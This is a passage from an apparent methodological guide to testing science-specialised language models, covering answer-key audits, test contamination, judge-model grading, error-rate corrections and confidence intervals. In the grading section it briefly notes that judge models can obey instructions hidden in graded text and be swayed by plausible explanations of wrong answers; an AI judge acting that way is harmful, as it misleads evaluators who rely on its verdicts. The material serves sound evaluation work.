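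Many of the faulty questions left out necessary information. In another of the reviewed tests, a problem required the energy of a quantum system but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two gave answers that differed by a factor of four. An advisory test includes incomplete questions on purpose, so its writers have to distinguish the deliberate gaps from the accidental ones. If the reference answer is a single figure, the question must contain everything needed to reach it, but if information is missing on purpose, the reference answer must specify what the model should ask for.

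### Auditing the answers with strong models

Strong models can help find errors in the answer key, even if the institute is not considering them for scientific advice.

1. Put the questions to several strong models from different developers. Pick out those on which most of the models agree with one another but not with the reference answer.
2. Mix in a similar number of questions on which the models match the reference answer.
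3. Give the mixed set to experts who did not write the reference answers, without telling them which questions are which. They should work out their own answers before they see the others.
4. Have them decide whether the question is clear and the reference answer correct, and only then judge the models' answers. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers worked in this order.
5. Correct an answer only where a source or a derivation supports the change. Repair or drop faulty questions, then grade every model again on the same final set.

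The mixing in step 2 guards against a bias in many audits. Reviewers who check only the answers marked wrong can find correct answers that were mismarked, but not wrong answers that were marked correct, so the audit can only raise a model's score on the questions it keeps. If the soil institute checked only its specialised model's failures, the audit would favour that model over the base model.

Ye, Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, audited a bioengineering test by giving experts from other research groups a mix of 40 multiple-choice questions that were either very easy or very hard for models. The experts did not know which were which. They flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal, although the groups that wrote the questions had already reviewed them. Because the 40 were extreme cases, the rate for all 380 questions may well be lower.

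Agreement among models is a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't prove the answer right. Ye and colleagues also found that the strongest models tended to fail on the same questions. If several models were trained on the institute's old guide, they will all give the old sulphur rate for oilseed rape, even though the reference answer is right.

### Keeping the test out of training

A specialised model has often been trained on the reports that the questions come from. This is acceptable in itself, since the training is meant to teach the model the literature. It becomes a problem when the training data also contain the test questions or close versions of them, because the model may then repeat an answer without being able to answer a similar question. For example, a test generated from the papers used to train AstroSage will probably reproduce some of the question-and-answer pairs in its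 training data.

An institute that trains its own model should withhold whole reports from the training data, along with their drafts, summaries and translations. If it splits the question-answer pairs at random instead, four of the five questions about a report could end up in the training data, and they may give away the answer to the fifth.

It is still useful to test the model on some reports it was trained on. If it beats its base model only on those, users should not expect the same improvement on new material. The base model's scores on the two groups of reports help show whether one group is harder.

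An institute that uses someone else's model can't withhold anything from training, but it can take test questions from reports published after every tested model's training cutoff. New reports often repeat old findings, so staff should check that the answers don't already appear in earlier publications.

Even a test from separate sources can make a fine-tuned model look better than it is. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on nearly 17,000 question-answer pairs about plants and took their test passages from a different collection. A biodiversity expert rated 100 answers, which averaged 4.74 out of 5 for accuracy. But each question came with the passage that contained the answer. For example, one passage described white hairs on the underside of the leaflets, and the question was what colour the hairs were. The score therefore measures reading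 comprehension, and treating it as a measure of botanical knowledge would overestimate the model. The paper also describes the reference answers as coming from the training set, so it is unclear how separate the test was.

Nainia and colleagues blame automatic scores that compare an answer's wording with that of the reference answer. They argue that these scores make fine-tuned models look too good, but their examples mainly show correct answers scoring too low. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, the correct answer about the white hairs scored 1.7 out of 100, while a list of plant organs with one missing scored 50.6. Still, a measure that rewards familiar wording could easily favour a fine-tuned model, which has learned the style of the reference answers. The study had no base model for comparison, so we can't tell from it how large any such advantage is. In the electrocardiogram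 study, the fine-tuned model led on wording scores but not when a cardiologist graded the answers.

### Finding near-copies

If the institute has the training data, it can search the data for each test question. A search for shared runs of, say, eight words finds copied text but misses paraphrases. A search by meaning finds more. It uses a program that represents each sentence as a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. This search also finds harmless matches, so a person has to read the closest ones and decide which are harmless.

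If the institute can't see the training data, it can alter a question so that the published answer is no longer correct. Many of the physicists in Chandra and colleagues' study did this with problems from their own papers. One of them changed a published problem from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the original paper online and used its five-dimensional formulas. For the lime question, the institute could change the measured pH on sandy cropland from 5.5 to 5.9. The rule then gives (6.7 − 5.9) × 6 = 4.8 tonnes per hectare, and a model that still answers 7 may be repeating a published answer.

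Turning off web search doesn't solve the problem. Many of the test questions depended on formulas from the literature, yet without search Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46 out of 50, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 with or without it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of that literature.

### Sealing the test

The soil institute can also spoil its test by adjusting the model's instructions until the score goes up, because the score then no longer predicts how the model will do on new questions. The International Network therefore recommends using one set of questions for adjustments and another for the final score, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. That would leave only 40 to 60 of the institute's 200 questions for the final score, so it would do better to save all 200 and write extra questions for adjustments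 from other reports.

The final questions and answers should stay on the institute's own machines as far as possible. Testing a commercial model over the internet reveals the questions to its provider, so the institute should first check whether the provider may keep them or use them for training. The institute should never send the provider the reference answers.

An independent body could also run the test. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme, launched in July 2026, in which organisations submit unpublished datasets and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the sealed data and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

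The programme can't yet help the soil institute. It started with results from one model on three tests, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but will add very few in the first phase.

Sealing a test also makes its errors harder to find. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official answers to CritPt, one of the physics tests they audited, so their experts had to work out every solution themselves. An institute that seals its own test should show the answers in confidence to a few outside experts, and have them recheck the answers whenever the underlying recommendations change.

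## Grading open-ended answers

After asking both models its 200 questions, the soil institute has 400 answers to grade. Comparing them with the reference answers is hard because a correct answer can take many forms, and good advice also includes conditions and warnings. Language models now do much of this grading, and their errors can rank the worse model above the better one.

### Comparing the wording

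The measures that require the least computation count the words an answer shares with the reference answer. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words and penalises answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference answer is "For crops on sandy soil at pH 5.5, spread about 7 tonnes of ground limestone per hectare." A model that writes the same sentence with 70 tonnes matches 16 of the 17 words and scores 94% on ROUGE-L. A model that answers "You need roughly 700 grams per square metre" gives the correct rate in other units but scores 8%.

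Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. BERTScore compares the two texts word by word, taking context into account, while cosine similarity compares a single embedding of each whole text. Both can give a paraphrase a high score. But sentences about 7 and 70 tonnes of lime have nearly the same subject and wording, so their embeddings are likely to be similar.

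Lama and colleagues compared these measures with a judge model's grades on their 204 astronomy problems. They averaged each measure and the grades for each of the 14 models, then calculated the correlation between each measure and the grades across the models. A correlation is 1 when two measures rise together in a straight line, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

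| Measure | Correlation with judged correctness |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.66 |
| BERTScore | −0.11 |
| BLEU | −0.60 |

Anyone choosing a model by BLEU would have tended to pick a worse one. AstroSage 70B, the large specialised model, had the highest BERTScore, although GPT-5.5 had more than twice its grade. Lama and colleagues suggest that specialised terminology can make an answer resemble the reference without making it correct. Even the 0.68 for ROUGE-L is weak support for using it to grade answers, because it comes from averages over models of very different strength and doesn't show that right answers score higher than wrong ones.

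Developers still report text-similarity scores. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) used ROUGE and two embedding measures alongside a judge model to test science-specialised models. An institute can use similarity scores to find empty, cut-off or copied answers, but not to decide which answers are correct.

### Matching an answer to a reference

A judge model can instead decide whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. This is much easier than deciding whether the answer is right without a reference. In the competition mathematics test by Chandak and colleagues, the large model DeepSeek v3 had an agreement score of 0.72 with the correct grades without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A judge with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference, so the reference mattered more than the size of the judge.

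The kind of error matters too, because a test of scientific advice is meant to catch wrong answers. When leading models graded answers to science and general-knowledge questions without a reference answer, more than 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct.

Matching works best when a question has one correct answer. The institute has recorded the acceptable values with each reference answer, so the judge can accept both 7 tonnes per hectare and 700 grams per square metre. But the judge can still overlook omissions, such as the missing question about the soil, and may reject a sound recommendation that the experts did not think of.

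### Rubrics

A rubric covers more of what makes advice good. It lists points that an answer should contain or avoid, each with a weight. A rubric for the lime question, when the farmer gives only the pH, might look like this:

| Point | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks about the soil and land use, or gives separate rates for them | 3 |
| Gives about 7 tonnes per hectare for crops on sandy soil | 2 |
| Recommends no lime for grass on peat at this pH | 3 |
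| Names the liming material | 1 |
| Limits the figures to the UK | 1 |
| Gives one rate for all soils | −4 |

The bare answer "7 tonnes per hectare" earns 2 points and loses 4. An answer that recommends 3 tonnes for grass on peat but meets every other point earns 7 out of 10. That could well be a passing grade, although following the advice would waste money and might harm the grass. The institute should therefore mark some points as critical and fail any answer that gets one of them wrong, whatever its total.

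Rubrics also make grades easier to check, because a reader can see which points an answer missed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade written legal answers, recommends rubrics as the default for assessments that others must be able to audit. But a rubric contains only what its writers foresaw. If a model invents a dangerous additive that no expert thought to list, the answer can still get full marks. Every rubric therefore needs a final point for serious errors not covered elsewhere.

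Agreement among judge models is a poor guide to whether a rubric works. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve rubrics by rewriting the points on which judges disagreed, using five judges and nearly 130,000 grading requests. On a set of news summaries, the judges agreed more with one another after the rewriting, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical answers and conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria. The institute should therefore try its rubrics on a few answers that experts have graded.

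### Checking claim by claim

Long answers can mix true and false statements. A grader can find the false ones by splitting an answer into single claims and checking each against a source. The share of supported claims is a useful measure of accuracy, but it doesn't account for anything the answer left out. To find omissions, the grader can also check the answer against a list of the claims a complete answer needs.

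Claim checking also lets evaluators test a judge model on answers with known errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a set of 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Every answer contains a random selection of the ten. Each missing claim is usually replaced by a sentence on the same topic that says something slightly different, so a judge can't rely on the topic alone to decide whether a claim is present. Judges made almost no errors on an earlier, easier version, so the researchers had to make the test harder to learn anything about them. The soil institute could create a similar test by changing details in its reference answers, such as replacing "ground limestone" with "gypsum".

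An answer can be bad advice even if every claim in it is true. For example, crops on sandy soil at pH 5.5 do need about 7 tonnes of lime per hectare, but that doesn't help a farmer who has described a peat meadow. Someone has to read the whole answer with the farmer's situation in mind.

### Grading by experts

Experts can grade open-ended answers and notice mistakes that nobody anticipated. Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis*, used expert grading to test GPT-4o on atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films for microelectronics and energy devices. Six specialists wrote 70 questions that a newcomer might ask an AI assistant. Seven specialists then graded the answers independently on four scales from 1 to 5. Each chose which answers to review, and together they produced 236 reviews.

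| Criterion | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Very low quality | Excellent | 3.7 |
| Specificity | Too broad | Targeted | 3.6 |
| Relevance | Irrelevant fluff | Relevant answer | 3.7 |
| Accuracy | All made up | All correct | 3.9 |

Accuracy received the highest average score, so grading accuracy alone would have slightly overstated the experts' overall rating of the model. Many answers were correct but too vague, such as those giving a range of growth rates where a specialist would expect a single figure. The experts also found at least five claims that the model appeared to have invented. When asked how to grow magnesium fluoride, the model suggested two gases as fluorine sources, but the experts could not find either in any published process for that material. The suggestion was plausible because both gases appear in the literature on related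 processes.

Experts who grade answers on a five-point scale should also record whether acting on each answer could cause serious harm, because an average score does not show this. For example, an answer that names two workable gases and two unworkable ones might get a 3 for accuracy, but a laboratory that chose one of the unworkable gases would lose time and money.

The experts' average marks for quality ranged from 3.2 to 4.1, but they reviewed different answers, so it is unclear how much of this variation was due to strictness. They gave 34 marks of 1 or 2 for quality, spread over 25 of the 70 answers, so at least 16 of those answers got a low mark from only one expert. The authors report that 36% of the questions received at least one low mark, but this percentage would probably rise with more reviewers even if the answers stayed the same.

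Experts can also separate style from substance when they grade each separately. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), official examiners graded legal rulings that language models had written for a Polish professional exam. They found the style and language excellent, but none of the rulings was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. Such fluent rulings could mislead people without legal training, according to the study.

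The main drawback of expert grading is its cost. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, notes that this cost has kept expert-graded tests small, and recommends starting with a set of questions graded by experts before moving to a larger set graded by a judge model.

### How far graders agree

Before relying on experts or a judge model, the institute should measure how closely its graders agree. The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading, because two graders who each pass 90% of the answers at random will agree on 82% of them.

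Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It uses the same formula as Scott's π, except that the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, comes from each grader's own pass rate and not from the average of the two. Suppose two experts grade 100 answers:

| | Second expert passes | Second expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First expert rejects | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

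They agree on 80 answers. By chance, they would both pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of answers and both reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so *P*ₑ is 50% and κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In a real case, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a judge model and human graders agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric points, with a κ of 0.76.

For grades on a scale, a weighted kappa treats a one-step difference as less serious than a four-step difference. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge gave the same grade as a panel of five experts on only 67% of items scored on a five-level scale, but 98.5% of its grades were within one level. The weighted kappa was 0.84, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts. Comparing a judge with individual experts in this way shows whether it disagrees with them more than they disagree with one another.

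A low kappa among experts can have several causes. To find out which one applies, the experts should first record their grades independently and then discuss the answers on which they differ. If one of them overlooked something, they correct the grade. If they read the rubric differently, they rewrite it and regrade every answer to that question. If they still disagree about the science, they bring in a third expert, as with the reference answers. The institute should keep the original grades, because a kappa calculated after the discussion would be too high.

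A majority vote would hide disagreements in which both sides have good support. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three trained examiners with 26 judge models on Thai bar-exam essays. It distinguishes correctness, which a reference answer can settle, from the quality of an interpretation, on which competent examiners may differ. Even when judge models agree closely, their grades may not cover the range of views that experts could reasonably hold.

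### What judge models get wrong

The best judge models now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, at least on some tasks. *InsightPro* (2026) reports a blind test in which three experts and several judge models scored 72 research ideas. The average correlation was 0.57 between experts, 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts, and 0.43 between a much smaller model and the experts. Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another on one of the six criteria, the soundness of the idea. The experts also agreed least on soundness, which is probably the most relevant of the six to scientific advice.

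Agreement also depends on the task. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tested whether models ask for clarification when a problem in computational science is incomplete or contradictory. On its two main measures, the kappa between judge models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.70, and was lowest on measures where the human graders had also disagreed most. The institute's questions with missing information require similar judgements.

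Judges also have known biases. *SoK* lists several from earlier research: their grades can change from run to run, they favour long answers, and they may obey instructions hidden in the text they are grading. Wrong answers with good explanations are a particular problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can process images as well as text. Adding an ordinary, plausible explanation to a wrong answer cut the rate at which they rejected it by about 13 percentage points on average. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no larger effect. Open-source judges were affected most, while two of the six commercial ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was added.

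Grading open-ended answers could make it harder to compare a specialised model fairly with its base model. The specialised model has learned to write like the literature of its field, so its wrong answers may come with better-sounding explanations.

The choice of judge can also change a ranking. Lama and colleagues used GPT-5 as their judge and then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade five models' answers.

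| Model | Average from GPT-5 | Average from Claude | Answers given the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.43 | 0.53 | 62% |
| AstroSage 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.33 | 0.49 | 61% |

Switching the judge from GPT-5 to Claude changed the scores of the two strongest models by only 0.01, but raised GPT-OSS 20B's score by 0.16. GPT-OSS 20B tied with AstroSage 70B, the specialised model, when GPT-5 was the judge, but was clearly ahead when Claude was. No expert graded the answers, so it is impossible to say which judge was right about AstroSage 70B.

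### Correcting for a judge's errors

If experts grade some of the same answers as the judge, the institute can estimate the judge's error rates and correct its overall score. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, which is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, *q*₀, which is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The answers that both have graded form the judge-checking set.

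Let θ be the model's true accuracy. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the wrong ones, so its overall pass rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Collecting the terms with θ gives *p* = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + 1 − *q*₀, and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and show when the raw pass rate is too high or too low. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true accuracy is (1 − *q*₀)/(2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁). For a judge with a sensitivity (*q*₁) of 0.9 and a specificity (*q*₀) of 0.7, this is 75%. The raw pass rate is too high for models below this accuracy and too low for those above it, so models look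 more alike than they are.

The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Because the correction divides by *J*, a smaller *J* magnifies errors in the numerator more. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate shifts the result by 1.25 points when *J* is 0.8 and by 10 points when *J* is 0.1. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity also contain errors, especially when the judge-checking set is small, and a small *J* magnifies those too.

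As a result, a judge may save less expert time than it seems to. For example, suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the model is right 55% of the time, and experts grade 100 answers. If the institute uses those grades to check the judge, and the judge then grades 200 other answers, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy is roughly 15 percentage points either way. (Over many repeated tests, intervals computed this way contain the true value 95% of the time.) Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the interval would be about 10.5 points either way. The experts' 100 grades alone give a slightly narrower interval, about 10 points either way.

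Lee and colleagues worked out that, even under the most favourable conditions, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on users' preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. A judge that compares answers with a reference should do better, because preferences are a matter of taste. On an easier test, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

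### Prediction-powered estimates

Another method starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge only to adjust them. It is called prediction-powered inference, and its estimate is

θ = (share correct according to experts) + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the expert-graded ones).

Suppose a judge grades 2,000 answers and passes 66%. Experts grade a random 100 of them and find 56 correct, while the judge passes 68 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is higher on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sampled answers are slightly better than average, so the estimate for the full set should be a little below 56%. With λ set to 1, it is 54%.

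In a refined version called PPI++, λ depends on how informative the judge is. For the judge in this example, λ would be about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 54.6%. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the experts' grades. It is then no more precise than an estimate from those grades alone, but it doesn't become very unstable as the correction formula does.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates become biased if the expert-graded answers come from a set on which the model is more or less accurate than on the test. The correction formula still works in this case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across the two sets. An institute that uses prediction-powered estimates should therefore draw its expert-graded answers at random from the answers it wants to score.

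### Why each model needs its own judge-checking set

Checking a judge model on one model's answers and assuming it is equally accurate on another's saves expert time, but it can make the worse model score higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the soil institute had used a judge model to grade its 400 answers. The judge accepts 95% of both models' correct answers. It rejects 90% of the base model's wrong answers but only 70% of the specialised model's, because those sound more expert.

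| | Base model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Correct answers passed, as a share of all answers | 57% | 52% |
| Wrong answers passed, as a share of all answers | 4% | 14% |
| Judge's pass rate | 61% | 66% |
| Corrected with the base model's error rates | 60% | 66% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 60% | 55% |

The specialised model is worse than the base model but has the higher raw pass rate, 65.8% against 61%. Correcting both rates with the grader's error rates on the base model's answers gives (0.61 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 = 60% for the base model and (0.658 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 = 66% for the specialised model, so the specialised model still ranks first. Using the grader's specificity on the specialised model's own answers, which is 0.70, gives that model (0.658 + 0.70 − 1)/0.65 = 55% and correctly ranks it below the base model.

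A shared correction could not have fixed the ranking with other numbers either. Using the same *q*₀ and *q*₁ for both models divides the raw difference between them by *J*. If the judge is better than chance, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw difference and is at least as large, so the correction makes a wrong ranking look more convincing.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Fiedler compared two general models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The correct answers were known, so Fiedler could calculate the models' true accuracies. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to check the judge and the rest as the test set.

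| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered (PPI++), own checking sets | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 |

(The differences are separate estimates, so they do not always equal the gap between the two columns.)

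Gemma was the better model, but the judge's raw grades put it nearly 13 points behind, and the shared correction widened the gap to 33. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference ran from −49 to −19, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the result. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the better model was also behind, by 11.5 points before the shared correction and 21.8 after it.

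In this case the judge treated the two models differently mainly when their answers were correct. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it was close to useless for grading Gemma. Using separate judge error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The prediction-powered estimate of the gap had the right direction but was about three times too large, and its interval of 9 to 20 points excluded the true value.

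Fiedler's judges had a difficult task because they were given neither a reference answer nor the model's final choice. A judge with a good reference answer should have a much higher *J*. But even with a moderate *J*, sharing a correction between models was not safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models truly differed by only 0.3 points, and Mistral Large's *J* did not differ detectably between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The prediction-powered estimate was −0.7 points, and its interval included the true value.

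A judge's error rates can also vary within one model's answers. For example, the judge may pass long wrong answers more readily than short ones. The institute can then estimate the error rates separately for long and short answers and combine the results, as Lee and colleagues suggest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a similar grouping. Each group needs enough expert grades of its own, so this is practical only for large tests.

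### A grading protocol

With 200 questions and two models, the soil institute can have experts grade every answer. At five minutes an answer, two experts would need about 33 hours each. A judge model is worthwhile when the test has thousands of answers, or when the institute wants to test each new version of its model. The following protocol covers both cases.

1. Experts write the reference answers and rubrics before they see any model's answers. They mark the critical points in each rubric, and the questions on which a wrong answer could do serious harm.

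2. Someone who will not grade removes the models' names, gives each answer a random number and shuffles them. The same experts grade both models' answers to a question, with other answers in between, so that a strict grader affects both models equally. Because style can still reveal a model, the experts also guess which model wrote each answer. If they often guess correctly, the grading was not really blind.

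3. Two experts independently grade every answer to a high-consequence question, including those that a judge has passed. Correcting the judge's average doesn't reveal which of the answers it passed are wrong.

4. For the remaining questions, the institute draws a random judge-checking set from each model's answers. Experts grade these without seeing the judge's verdicts.

5. The judge grades one answer at a time, with the question, the reference answer and the rubric. Its version and instructions stay the same throughout, and it grades some answers twice to show how much its verdicts change from run to run.

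6. The institute reports the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with confidence intervals, along with the raw and corrected scores. If *J* is low for either model, or if the raw and corrected scores rank the models differently, experts grade the remaining answers as well.

7. The overall score combines the experts' results on high-consequence questions with the corrected results on the others, each weighted by its share of real enquiries. The score on high-consequence questions also appears separately.

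8. Whenever the tested model, the judge or the judge's instructions change, experts grade a new judge-checking set. If only the judge or its instructions have changed, they can reuse their old grades and just run the new judge on the same answers.

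## Error bars for a score from a small test

Experts judged that the specialised soil-science model answered 110 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 55%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. Error bars show how large such chance differences could be, but most evaluators leave them out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers include any statistics.

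### Accuracy on these questions and on all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the test.

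If the soil model always gave the same answers and the experts made no mistakes, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 55%, with no error bars. But farm advisers will ask other questions, so the institute needs the generalised accuracy. Its interval is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions. The usual formula, given below, suits generalised accuracy but, according to NIST's summary of the report, makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide.

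Neither kind of interval corrects for a biased selection of questions. If the institute took them from help-desk records, which contain too many difficult problems, a larger test would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Repeated runs and changes in wording

Besides the choice of questions, a score depends on how the model happens to answer on a given run, how someone words the question and who grades the answer. (A judge model's errors add uncertainty of their own, as the grading example showed.)

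In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated runs and changes in wording affected the scores of 18 general models. Their test has 136 groups of four questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group has one original question and three variants with different names, order or layout. The team asked every question six times and calculated both the ordinary accuracy and a strict score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16.

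A single wrong answer greatly lowers the strict score. If a model is right in five of the six runs on a question, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no error, so the question scores 1/3. If it is right in four runs, the question scores 1/15. The score for a group is the product of its four question scores.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
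| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (±1.5) | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% (±2.2) | 73.7% (±7.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (±2.6) | 63.0% (±7.6) |

GPT-6.2 Astra is 6.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on ordinary accuracy and 29.4 points ahead on the strict score. Refusals explain about 4 points of Opus's shortfall, and much of the rest arises because even a small error rate compounds when all 16 answers must be right. If Gemini 4 Neon's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 0.968¹⁶ = 59% of the time. Its strict score is much higher than that because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time, and half from questions it missed only sometimes.

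These percentages don't carry over to soil science, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and most of the errors were in reading images. But the two scores have different uses in any field. Ordinary accuracy is the chance that an adviser who asks once gets a right answer. The strict score matters when many farmers ask versions of the same question and will all act on the answers. It also needs a larger test, because its error bars in the table are about three times as wide as those for ordinary accuracy.

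### What repeated runs can and cannot do

Running the test several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of runs per question. *V* measures how much the model's chance of being right varies between questions, and *W* measures how much its results vary between runs on the same question. Adding questions reduces the error from both sources of variation, while adding runs per question reduces only the error from *W*.

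In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so four runs narrow it by 29% and unlimited runs by 42%.

For many models, repeating the questions helps less than this. If a model is always right about crops on sand and always wrong about grass on peat, *W* is zero and repeating the questions adds nothing. A repeat is as useful as a new question when *V* is zero, as it is for a model that is right eight times in ten on every question.

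Treating repeated runs of a question as new questions makes a test look far more precise than it is. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) ran several models 30 times on a single scenario. When a behaviour appeared in all 30 runs, the 95% interval for its frequency was 89% to 100%, but the study warns that this interval applies only to that scenario. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that intervals were typically about four times as wide when they allowed for shared prompts as when they ignored them. An institute that runs its test several times should therefore average the runs for each question first, then calculate the error bars from those averages.

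Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, just to get steadier scores. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero it always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. *W* falls to zero, but *V* triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run stays the same, and repeats can no longer reduce it. The test would also measure the model at a setting its users may not have.

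### The usual formula and where it breaks

For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of an observed accuracy *a* on *n* independent questions is

SE = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

and the usual 95% interval is *a* ± 1.96 × SE. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

Suppose a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20) = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 77% to 103%, above the maximum possible score. If the model answers all 20 correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 questions are enough to establish its accuracy with certainty.

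The formula breaks down because it calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy, which can be far off in a small test. The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every possible true accuracy θ for which the observed result would not be surprising, using the standard error that θ itself implies:

|*a* − θ| ≤ *z*√(θ(1 − θ)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

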